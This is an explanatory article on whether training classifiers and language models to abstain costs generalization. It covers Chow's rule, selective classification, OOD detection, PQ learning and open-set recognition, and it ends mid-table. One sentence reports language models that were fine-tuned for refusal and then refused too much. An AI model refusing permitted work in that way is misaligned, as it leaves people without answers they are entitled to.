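# Does teaching a model to abstain reduce its ability to generalize?

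## How a model declines to answer, and what that can cost

In machine learning, a model abstains when it declines to answer. An image classifier might reject a photograph instead of labelling it, and a language model might write "I don't know". A model that cannot abstain produces an output for every input, even one that resembles nothing in its training data, and it can assign high confidence to a wrong output. Abstention prevents some of these errors, but it may also remove good answers. Much of a model's value lies in generalization, which means giving right answers on inputs that differ from the training data, and a cautious model is most likely to abstain on those same inputs.

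*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that sorts photographs into apes and bears. Its new pictures include two apes of breeds absent from the training photographs, a meerkat, and a house number. "Ape" is still the right label for the new breeds, and a classifier that has learned what apes have in common has a fair chance of giving it. Neither label is right for the meerkat or the house number, so ideally the classifier would answer on the apes and abstain on the other two. But all four pictures are unfamiliar, so training it to abstain on unfamiliar pictures may make it abstain on the apes as well.

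In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Abstaining would have been better, since a model can't work out a birthday that its training text omits. The sum of two long numbers may also be missing from that text, but it follows from the rules of arithmetic, and a model that abstained on every new sum would be useless as a calculator.

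Models also decline for reasons unrelated to competence. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, distinguishes questions that have no answer, questions the model is likely to get wrong, and questions whose answers would conflict with human values. Refusing a harmful request belongs to the last group and is a separate subject from whether a model can recognize the limits of its competence.

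### Two ways for an input to be unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution when it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different one. The term OOD covers two situations. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer is still one the model was trained to give. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned from photographs of cats and is then given paintings of cats. Image noise, bad weather and a different hospital's scanner also cause covariate shift. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class or subject absent from training, such as an airplane shown to a classifier that has only the labels "cat" and "dog".

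A classifier with a fixed list of labels can therefore extrapolate usefully (give right answers on inputs that differ from the training data) only under covariate shift. Under semantic shift, every label is wrong, so abstaining is the best available response.

### What should a model reject?

Three research traditions have grown up around this problem, and they disagree about which inputs deserve rejection.

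Selective classification aims to reject wrong predictions. A selective classifier combines an ordinary classifier with a rule that decides, for each input, whether to answer. Usually the rule computes a confidence score and compares it with a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, selective risk is the share of its answers that are wrong, and selective accuracy is the share that are right.

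OOD detection aims to flag inputs from a different source than the training data, in practice mostly inputs with semantic shift, meaning they belong to classes absent from training. Open-set recognition requires a model to label known classes accurately and reject unknown ones. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), the two fields largely address the same problem but test it differently. Open-set researchers typically split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown and discourage extra training data, while OOD researchers treat one whole dataset as familiar and other datasets as foreign.

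The table shows what a perfect rule of each kind would do with four pictures sent to the ape-and-bear classifier, if "foreign source" is read literally.

| Picture and predicted label | Selective classification | OOD detection | Open-set recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bear, labelled "bear" | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Familiar bear, labelled "ape" | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Ape of a new breed, labelled "ape" | Accept | Reject | Accept |
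| Meerkat, labelled "bear" | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The third row is the difficult case. A detector of foreign sources works exactly as intended when it rejects the new ape, but the user loses a correct answer. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish a "failure label", which depends on whether this classifier got the input wrong, from an "outlier label", which does not depend on the classifier.

Yang and colleagues cite work in which most earlier OOD detectors reacted more to covariate shift than to semantic shift. Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark included a popular detector that scores each image by the distance between its internal representation and those of the training images. On images of known categories but unseen sub-categories, selective risk averaged over all thresholds (lower is better) was 0.158 with the distance score and 0.070 with the probability of the classifier's top label.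 On images of unknown classes from a related dataset, the distance score did slightly better, at 0.219 against 0.238.

A classifier's uncertainty is also an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a cat-and-dog classifier can label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs. A photograph like those in the training data leaves a classifier uncertain if it contains several objects, because more than one label fits. Scores based on uncertainty barely separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

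One response is to run both tests, as in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026). The model first checks whether an input is foreign and then, if it passes, whether the predicted label can be trusted. It answers only when both scores clear their thresholds. The paper's evaluation counts every accepted foreign input as an error. That is right for a handwritten digit shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, but if paintings of cats were classed as foreign, each correct "cat" would also count as an error.

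Sometimes, though, a designer wants a model to reject everything unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues define OOD detection more broadly, as finding inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". They mention medical image classification as a field where one may prefer predictions only on data just like the training data, and so deliberately accept losing answers on other inputs.

### When an answer is worth giving

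How cautious should a model be? It depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points, where the Greek letter lambda stands for the error penalty. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ.

Abstaining scores exactly 0. Answering is better whenever p − λ + λp is above 0, that is, whenever

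p > λ / (1 + λ).

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, whose *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) described the optimal rejection rule and its tradeoff between errors and rejections. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based model behind it. The condition is simpler when written as odds: p/(1 − p) > λ. With a penalty of 4, a model should answer only if its odds of being right are better than 4 to 1.

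At λ = 0 the threshold is zero and guessing never lowers the score. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models reward guessing in this way, because they give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, so a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. This is Chow's rule solved for the penalty instead of the threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise states the payoffs in prompts for 11 language models. One version deducts 100 points for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being correct is above about 0.99.

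Under Chow's rule, an input's unfamiliarity matters only so far as it lowers the model's chance of being right. Heng and Soh reach the same conclusion from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. They show that the best score for selecting which inputs to answer compares how typical an input is of those the classifier gets right with how typical it is of those it gets wrong. Both groups may include shifted inputs.

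Using the rule requires an estimate of p. The model's confidence can serve as that estimate if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. Of all answers given with confidence 0.8, for example, four in five should be correct. A calibrated model does not necessarily rank its answers well from most to least reliable. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that the usual corrections rescale confidence without changing this ranking, so the model still answers the same inputs at any given coverage. Temperature scaling, the most common correction, can change the ranking slightly. These corrections help a designer set the threshold correctly, but they rarely improve the available trade-offs between coverage and accuracy.

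### A hundred questions

Suppose a calibrated model is given 100 questions. It has a 0.95 chance of being right on each of 40 questions, a 0.6 chance on each of another 30, and a 0.2 chance on each of the last 30. If it answers all 100, it should get 38 + 18 + 6 = 62 right and 38 wrong.

With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.5, so the model declines to answer the hardest 30 questions. With a penalty of 4, the threshold is 0.8, and it answers only the easiest 40.

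| Error penalty λ | Threshold | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Selective risk | Right answers withheld | Risk with perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 62 | 38 | 38% | 0 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 70% | 56 | 14 | 20% | 6 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 40% | 38 | 2 | 5% | 24 | 0% |

The coverage and selective-risk columns give three points on the model's risk–coverage curve, the standard plot of selective risk against coverage for a selective classifier. Selective risk is 5% up to 40% coverage, rises to 20% at 70% coverage, and reaches 38% when the model answers everything. The penalty changes the point on the curve at which the model should operate, but not the curve itself.

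The curve also shows that as the model abstains more, it gives up more right answers for each error it avoids. Dropping the hardest 30 questions avoids 24 wrong answers and gives up 6 right ones. Dropping the middle 30 as well avoids only 12 more wrong answers and gives up 18 more right ones. This second step lowers the total score if each error loses 1 point, but raises it if each error loses 4. At the higher penalty, answering 70 questions would gain 56 points and lose 56, for a total of zero, while answering 40 would give a total of 30.

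The last column of the table shows the results of a perfect ordering, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot use this ordering as a point of comparison. If a model's accuracy on all inputs is a, perfect ordering gives no errors up to coverage a, and a selective accuracy of a/c at any larger coverage c. With perfect ordering, the model in the example could answer 62 questions without a mistake. The gap between the real curve and this ideal shows how much right and wrong answers overlap in the model's confidence ranking.

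This arithmetic assumes that the model's probabilities are correct, an assumption that is least safe on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the 40 "easy" questions come from a new subject, on which the model still reports a probability of 0.95 but is right only 70% of the time. With a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, it answers them all, gets 28 right and 12 wrong, and scores −20, which is worse than if it had answered none of them. Rabanser and Papernot found a similar pattern in image classifiers, whose curves fell further below the ideal as the images became more distorted.

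### Three different costs

The model withholds the 24 right answers missing at the higher penalty because its confidence in them falls below the threshold. It has lost no ability, since it would still give these answers if forced. Lowering the threshold brings them back, along with 36 errors. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable when a confidence score ranks some wrong answers above or level with right ones. A score that orders answers better withholds fewer right ones at the same risk. How many are worth withholding depends on λ, which is a judgment about the application, not a property of the model.

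Lost ability is more serious than withheld answers because adjusting the threshold cannot restore it. Training a model to abstain changes its parameters, and the changed model may no longer be able to produce answers it once got right. Lost ability and withheld answers can look identical from the outside. Suppose a second model starts out the same as the one in the example, and after abstention training it answers 40 of the 100 questions, 38 of them correctly. Its results would match those of the original model at a penalty of 4.

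Making both models answer every question shows whether the retrained model has lost right answers or is only withholding them. The original model's forced-answer accuracy, the share of questions it gets right when it can't abstain, is 62%. If the retrained model scores 50%, it has lost 12 of the 24 right answers missing from its output and is withholding the other 12. If it still scores 62%, it has lost none on balance and is withholding all 24.

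An image classifier is easy to test for lost ability, because the tester can ignore the threshold and read off the top label. A language model is harder to test, because the tester has to remove the "I don't know" option or instruct the model to guess, and a poor guess may reflect the instruction as much as any missing ability. The test also has to include unfamiliar inputs, since accuracy on familiar ones can hold steady while generalization gets worse. When Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to be uncertain about a collection of foreign images, its accuracy fell on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with a loss of more than 10% under covariate shift. A model can also withhold answers and lose ability at the same time. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which language models given full fine-tuning for refusal both refused too much and forgot general skills.

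Leaving out forced-answer accuracy can make a harmful method look good. Jaeger and colleagues note that a method that damages the classifier may create new errors that are easy to spot, and so score higher on error detection. In one of their comparisons, ConfidNet, which trains an extra component to estimate confidence, detected errors better than a method based on dropout, which averages many runs of the network with random parts switched off. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and it did better on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, once accuracy was counted too, with an average selective risk of 0.067 against ConfidNet's 0.073.

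Both forced-answer accuracy and the risk–coverage curve are needed, because training can preserve accuracy while making the model worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Li, Sha and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the standard way and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix slightly raised accuracy and made handwritten digits easier to flag as unfamiliar, but it ranked right and wrong answers on familiar photographs less well. Such a model can be as capable as before and still have to withhold more right answers to reach the same risk.

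A model can be made to abstain without losing ability. Heng and Soh leave the classifier untouched and change only the rule that decides when to answer, so its accuracy when forced to answer every question cannot fall. It remains unclear whether training produces better abstention than a frozen model can achieve, and whether that improvement must reduce ability. Yang and colleagues think there may be an inherent trade-off when one network has to both answer and decide when to abstain, while using a separate detector requires running two models. A fall in accuracy under one training method does not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, and a single method that improved abstention as much without the fall would be strong evidence against it.

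The remaining loss comes from inputs that no method could tell apart with the available data. Among the 30 questions on which the model has a 0.6 chance of being right, suppose nothing in the data separates the 18 it will get right from the 12 it will get wrong. Answering all 30 lets through the 12 errors, declining all 30 loses the 18 right answers, and choosing at random does some of both. Rabanser and Papernot identify five sources of the gap between a real curve and the ideal one, and they regard only noise in the labels as irreducible. Better models, better ordering and more data can shrink the rest.

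Here "necessary" is a mathematical claim about all possible methods. Researchers can prove it for worst-case inputs, but it always holds relative to some body of information. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The training task hadn't required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and a distance-based detector did barely better than chance (AUROC 0.537). Even with a far larger network trained on internet-scale data, a simple linear classifier that had seen labelled examples of both familiar and foreign images fell more than five percentage points short of perfect separation. The paper calls this error irreducible, which is fair for detectors that must work with those features, but a network that had learned the label "dog" would have had different features.

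## Guarantees that hold for every possible input

Learning theory studies mathematically how well a program can predict after seeing a limited number of examples. Its standard guarantees cover only new inputs from the same source as the training data. A smaller body of theorems covers inputs from anywhere. These theorems let the learner abstain, because no such guarantee is possible otherwise. They start from a hypothesis class, which is a set of candidate rules for labelling inputs, and most assume that one of these rules is correct.

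### Answering only where the data settle the label

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies a learner that must never make an error. The learner keeps every hypothesis that labels all the training examples correctly. If these hypotheses agree on a new input, it gives their common label; otherwise it abstains. Its answers are always correct because the true rule is one of the hypotheses it keeps.

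No error-free strategy answers more inputs than abstaining only when hypotheses that fit the data disagree. Suppose a learner answers "positive" on an input where two such hypotheses disagree. The one that predicts "negative" could be the true rule, in which case the learner is wrong. No method can tell which label is right without more data or a narrower hypothesis class.

How much the learner can answer depends heavily on the class. Suppose the learner has six training examples on a number line, with 1, 2 and 3 labeled negative and 5, 6 and 7 labeled positive.

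| Hypothesis class | Where the learner abstains | Response at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds (negative below some point, positive above it) | Between 3 and 5 | Positive |
| Intervals (positive between two points, negative elsewhere) | Between 3 and 5, and above 7 | Abstains |
| All functions | Everywhere except the six examples | Abstains |

With thresholds, the learner abstains only in the gap between the closest examples with opposite labels. Every threshold that fits the data puts 100 on the positive side, so the learner can answer far outside the range of its data. More examples also shrink the gap. If 99 examples fall at random across a range and the true threshold is well inside it, the gap takes up about 2% of the range on average. With the class of all functions, each new example settles only its own label. The learner abstains on every unseen number, because one function that fits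 the data labels it positive and another, identical everywhere else, labels it negative.

All three learners have the same data, so the ability to extrapolate must come from the assumption about the class. That assumption can be wrong. If the true rule is an interval that ends at 50, the threshold learner gives a wrong answer at 100 despite its guarantee. Choosing the larger class would have prevented this error, but the learner would then also have abstained between 7 and 50, where the threshold learner is right.

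For a finite class F and m training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, coverage on new inputs from the training source is at least

1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the cautious learner answers at least 93% of inputs. The bound for an ordinary learner, which answers every input, depends on the logarithm of |F|, the number of hypotheses, instead of on |F| itself, and allows errors on only 0.1% of inputs. If the cautious learner rejected the full 7%, the ordinary learner would have answered nearly all of those inputs correctly. The cautious learner has not lost the ability to answer them, because it is an ordinary classifier with an added option to abstain. El-Yaniv and Wiener also show that the dependence on |F| cannot be avoided in the worst case.

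For infinite hypothesis classes, coverage can fall to zero. In one construction, the hypotheses are straight lines, and all inputs lie on two arcs that bulge toward each other, one positive and one negative. The lines that fit the training data agree only inside the two polygons whose corners are training points. A new point on an arc falls just outside its polygon, so at least one of these lines misclassifies it. The learner therefore abstains on every new input, however many examples it has, although with enough data any of these lines would label almost all new inputs correctly. Coverage may be higher on real data. If the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, coverage approaches 100% as the data grow.

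### How many don't-knows does one mistake save?

A learner can do better if someone supplies the right answer each time it abstains. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) calls this KWIK learning. An adversary picks the inputs one at a time, and the learner must either answer correctly or say "I don't know". The aim is to limit how many times it abstains.

KWIK learners can extrapolate too. In one example, the cost of crossing a road is a weighted sum of three known features, with unknown weights. The learner has seen that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. It has never seen (0, 1, 1), but these features equal the first road's minus the second's, so the cost must be 2. The data do not determine the cost of (0, 0, 1), so the learner must answer "I don't know".

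The general method for a finite class H is enumeration, in which the learner again answers only when all surviving hypotheses agree. Each don't-know reveals a label that eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner can say it at most |H| − 1 times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with n regulars. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. With 10 regulars, a learner that memorized the outcome for each group might need 1,024 don't-knows. Enumeration needs at most 89, because there are only 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker.

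For other classes, the number of don't-knows can be very large. Suppose exactly one of 2ⁿ inputs is positive. A learner that may never err must say "I don't know" to each new input until the positive one appears, which can take 2ⁿ − 1 rounds. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, point out that a learner allowed a single mistake needs no don't-knows. It answers "negative" until it makes that mistake, which identifies the positive input.

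"Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions" proves that for any finite hypothesis class H, a learner allowed k mistakes needs at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) don't-knows. With one mistake allowed, the learner counts how many of the hypotheses still consistent with the data favour each label. If the smaller group has at least √|H| members, it says "I don't know". The correct label then eliminates at least √|H| hypotheses, so this can happen at most √|H| times. If the smaller group has fewer members, the learner answers with the majority. If that answer is wrong, fewer than √|H| hypotheses remain. From then on, the learner says "I don't know" whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree, and each correct label eliminates at least one of them, so it needs fewer than √|H| further don't-knows. The total is at most 2√|H|, which a refinement reduces to about √(2|H|).

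For a class of one million hypotheses, the bounds are as follows.

| Mistakes allowed | Maximum number of don't-knows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 (about 1,414 with the refinement) |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 20 | 0 |

Almost all the "don't know" answers in the first row serve to rule out one last mistake. The general algorithm is slow because it must track every hypothesis, but Sayedi and colleagues give fast versions for two common hypothesis classes.

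KWIK learning has two limitations as a model of deployed systems. It assumes the learner gets the right answer after each abstention, which users rarely supply, and it lets a very powerful adversary choose the inputs. Even when the learner only has to find a threshold, an adversary that can choose any real number can keep picking points in the gap where the threshold might still lie, so there is no limit on the number of don't-knows.

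### Learning from unlabelled test inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) replaces this feedback with a batch of unlabelled test inputs that the learner sees in advance. The learner also has labelled examples from a training distribution P. The test inputs can come from any other distribution Q, hence the name PQ learning. The true rule is the same under both distributions, so this is covariate shift with no limit on its severity.

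The learner needs to see the test inputs because an imperfect classifier gets some inputs wrong, and the test set might consist of thousands of near-copies of one of them. Each copy looks normal by itself, but a dense cluster of them is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this by taking handwritten letters that a classifier got wrong and making 3,000 copies of each, changing one pixel slightly each time. SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to abstain without seeing test inputs, accepted these copies and mislabelled them.

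The paper's main algorithm, Rejectron, works in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same class for a rival that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which the two differ. Then search for another rival on the inputs that remain.
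4. Stop when no rival disagrees on more than a fraction ε.

The true rule is one of the possible rivals, so when the search stops, h misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the test inputs without Rejectron rejecting them. Rejectron also never rejects a training example and stops within 1/ε rounds, which together limit how often it rejects new inputs from P.

The bounds depend on the class's VC dimension d, a measure of flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination: 1 for thresholds and 3 for straight lines in a plane. With n labelled examples and n unlabelled test inputs, define

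ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron answers wrongly on at most a fraction 2ε* of inputs from Q and rejects at most a fraction ε* of inputs from P. For d = 10, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, these limits are 6.8% errors on Q and 3.4% rejections on P. Since straight lines have a finite VC dimension, Rejectron would also answer most new points on the two arcs. A learner that can never err answers none of them, so allowing a few errors again greatly increases coverage.

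Guarding against an arbitrary Q takes more data than ordinary learning. Ignoring logarithms, the bound shrinks like √(d/n) rather than d/n, so halving it takes about four times as many examples instead of twice as many. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can improve on this rate.

### What the guarantee leaves open

PQ learning limits rejections on P, but useful extrapolation depends on how many inputs from Q get an answer. One general limit on rejections there is

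rejections on Q ≤ rejections on P + total variation distance between P and Q.

The total variation distance measures how little two distributions overlap, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they share nothing. Suppose 30% of test inputs are of a kind absent from training and the rest resemble the training data. The distance is then 0.3, so a learner that rejects 3.4% of training-like inputs will reject at most 33.4% of test inputs. This limit can be loose, and Goldwasser and colleagues also give tighter ones. For example, if some inputs are at most twice as common under the test distribution Q as under the training distribution P, rejecting them removes a share of Q that is at most twice the learner's rejection rate on P. But no such limit applies to inputs that never occur under P, so if the distributions do not overlap at all, the learner may reject every test input.

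An algorithm can meet the PQ guarantee whether it answers every test input or none. Suppose the training inputs are numbers between 0 and 10, the true rule is a threshold at 4, and the test inputs are numbers between 20 and 30. Rejectron, using the class of thresholds, finds no threshold that fits the training labels and disagrees with h above 20, so it answers every test input correctly. The paper also describes URejectron, which ignores the labels and looks for any two hypotheses that agree on the training inputs but differ on the test inputs. Thresholds at 15 and 40 both label everything below 10 negative but disagree on everything between 20 and 30, so URejectron rejects the whole test set. Both algorithms meet the guarantee perfectly because they make no errors on Q and reject nothing from P.

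The letter experiments raise the same problem. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on lower-case letters and tested them on an equal mix of lower-case and capital letters. A simple form of URejectron rejected mostly capitals, which they count as a success. But a capital A has the same label as a lower-case a in this experiment, so rejecting it loses a correct answer whenever the classifier would have recognized it. SelectiveNet rejected 21% of lower-case letters and 46% of the mixed set, but we can't tell how many of those rejections prevented errors without knowing how accurate the classifier is on capitals when it has to answer.

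Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, address part of the problem by charging for abstentions on the test inputs themselves. An error costs 1 and an abstention costs a fixed amount α. (In the terms of Chow's rule, α = 0.2 corresponds to an error penalty λ of 4.) Their algorithm considers every classifier that fits the training labels and works out the loss if that classifier were the true one. It then chooses where to abstain so that the worst of these losses is as small as possible. The expected loss per test input is at most

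α × (total variation distance) + 2d log₂(3n) / n.

With α = 0.2, a distance of 0.1, d = 10 and n = 1,000,000, the bound is 0.0204, and nearly all of that is the loss from abstaining on the unfamiliar tenth of the inputs. The second term shrinks at the ordinary rate, d/n, because the algorithm has no separate guarantee about rejections on P. In the threshold example, the algorithm would answer every number between 20 and 30, since all the classifiers that fit the data agree there. The bound does not reflect this success. When P and Q do not overlap, the bound is slightly above α, the loss from abstaining on everything.

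### Rejecting a whole test set, or stopping partway

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) also lets a learner abstain, but with a single decision about the whole test set. The learner either accepts the test set and guarantees a low error rate, or rejects all of it. One of the paper's algorithms computes statistics such as averages and correlations for the training inputs and for the test inputs, and rejects if the two sets of statistics differ noticeably. The definition requires the learner to accept if the training and test distributions are identical, but allows it to reject any shifted test set, even one that the classifier would label perfectly.

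*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the training distribution can be anything, an efficient method for making this all-or-nothing decision yields one for judging each input, and vice versa. Both tasks are probably intractable even for linear classifiers, unless the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set. Assumptions about the training distribution also help. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives much faster PQ algorithms for several classes of classifiers when the training inputs are, for instance, uniformly random strings of bits. These algorithms still limit rejections only on the training distribution.

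*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert. A driving program might have full recordings of the expert's actions in one city but, from a second city, only dashcam footage that shows where the expert went. The program follows one policy (a rule for choosing actions) that fits the recordings from the first city, and compares it with a few other policies that also fit, called "validators". It stops at the first step where any validator would act differently.

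The number of validators depends on the error rate the designer will tolerate, not on the length of the journey. The proof uses symmetry. If K validators and one challenger come from the same random draw, the challenger is the first to disagree with the program's policy at most one time in K + 1. The final guarantee is that the program rarely stops in the training city and, in the new city, performs almost as well as the expert would until it stops. A program that stopped immediately in the new city would also satisfy this guarantee.

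### Recognizing foreign inputs without having seen any

All these guarantees assume that each test input has a correct label that the learner can predict. Under semantic shift, some inputs belong to classes absent from training, and an out-of-distribution detector must recognize them after training only on known classes. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends work from 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that this is impossible in several settings, but they note that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

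*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines which conditions make detection possible. If familiar and foreign inputs overlap, no detector can be perfect. Ruling out overlap is not enough, because foreign inputs could still lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones, and any finite set of examples fits infinitely many ways of separating the two. The table lists what each further assumption achieves. The last column shows whether the learner can know in advance how many examples it needs for a given accuracy.

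| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Can a detector eventually learn? | Number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between familiar and foreign inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| A smooth probability density for either kind of input | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
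| A convex region and a probability density for familiar inputs | Yes | No |

In the minimum-distance case, foreign inputs are always more than a distance τ from familiar ones, so any input within τ of a training example must be familiar. The detector accepts those inputs and rejects the rest, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all familiar inputs. But the theory ignores the classifier's labels, so it can't be used to count how many correct answers the detector withholds. If photographs of a new breed of ape lie farther than τ from every training photograph, the detector rejects them even if the classifier would have labelled them correctly.

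### Which assumptions might real data satisfy?

Garov and Chaudhuri think a gap between familiar and foreign inputs is plausible when the two differ in subject or style, especially in the internal representation of a well-trained network. They note that popular benchmarks have such gaps. Harder cases may lack one, such as the dog images that Li, Lu and colleagues gave their small network.

The assumption that the true rule belongs to a known, limited class is hard to apply to neural networks, because a large network can fit almost any labelling of its training data. A learner that answered only when all the networks that fit the data agreed would abstain on almost every new input, much as it would if the class contained every function. Networks do extrapolate in practice, so training must favour some of the rules that fit over others. A guarantee for networks would have to describe that preference,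 which the theorems above do not.

Real labels also contain errors. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best classifier in the class is wrong on up to 2% of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that its errors on Q and its rejections on P are both below 5%. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2011) prove a more favorable result in *Agnostic Selective Classification* for training and test inputs that come from the same source. Under certain conditions, a learner can match the best classifier in its class by abstaining on a region that shrinks as the data grow.

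Other assumptions of PQ learning are easier to meet. Unlabelled test inputs are available whenever a system processes images in batches or rechecks each day's decisions overnight. The true labelling rule stays fixed for handwriting, but it changes for content moderation when a new law makes some content illegal. Overlap between the training and test distributions varies most. If a new hospital sends mostly ordinary scans and a few unusual ones, the limit on rejections is informative. But the limit would allow a classifier trained on photographs to reject every input if it were given only paintings. How many paintings it can safely label depends on the assumptions about them built into its hypothesis class.

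## Open-set recognition: is a better classifier better at spotting the unknown?

Open-set recognition requires a classifier to label known classes and reject unknown ones. In experiments, the classifiers with the best accuracy on known classes were usually also the best at rejecting unknown ones. The two tasks can still seem to conflict, because a classifier that applies its labels to new images will sometimes apply them to images of unknown classes. The first formal definition of the problem, which predates these experiments, includes this conflict.

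### Open space risk

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) starts from a linear classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds. The classifier labels everything on one side of a flat plane "dog", however far it is from any dog in the training data. If a raccoon falls on that side, the classifier calls it a dog.

The paper uses the term "open space" for the region far from the training data. The open space risk of a classifier f is

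R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier gives the label and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large ball that contains O and all the training examples of the class. The ratio is the share of the labelled region that lies in open space.

Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 100, the positive training examples are 5, 6 and 7, and everything above 10 counts as open space. A classifier that labels every number above 4 positive covers 96 units, 90 of them in open space, so its risk is 90/96, or about 0.94. One that labels only the numbers from 4 to 10 positive has a risk of 0. The formula does not use the true labels in open space, so these values are the same whether the numbers above 10 are really positive or negative.

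Training then minimizes open space risk plus a weighted measure of error on the training examples. Neither part rewards a right answer far from the training data, so the definition treats extrapolation as a risk. Scheirer and colleagues justify this with the principle of indifference, which treats every label as equally likely when there is no evidence about a distant region. That is reasonable if nothing is known about the true rule, but a designer with good reason to assume the rule is a threshold has evidence about distant numbers. The paper presents its formula as one possibility and allows for others that include how serious each error is and how probable each class is.

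The definition also depends on how one measures distance. The pixels of a painting of a cat differ greatly from those of a photograph of one, but a good network may represent the two similarly. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) pointed out that deep networks did not satisfy the formal definition even with a confidence threshold. A threshold helped somewhat, but the networks still accepted "fooling images", which are unrecognizable to people but receive confident labels. Over the next few years, researchers developed increasingly elaborate methods for rejecting unknown classes.

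### Ordinary training catches up

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) asked whether these methods were necessary. They trained a small network on some classes of a dataset and tested whether its confidence could be used to tell new images of those classes from images of the remaining classes. The datasets included handwritten digits, house numbers and small photographs. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, the network learned six classes and the other four were treated as unknown. On the harder TinyImageNet, it learned 20 classes and the other 180 were unknown.

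The comparison covered an ordinary classifier and two versions of ARPL, a specialized method that learns what each class is not. Across methods and datasets, accuracy on known classes correlated with detection of unknown ones at 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

Vaze and colleagues then improved the ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied alterations of the training images, and label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence. They also scored each image by its top logit instead of its top probability. A logit is the network's raw score before conversion to a probability, and the conversion discards information about how strongly the network responded to the image. The table gives the AUROC for separating known from unknown classes, which is the chance that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one.

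| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, earlier published result | 0.677 | 0.577 | 0.790 |
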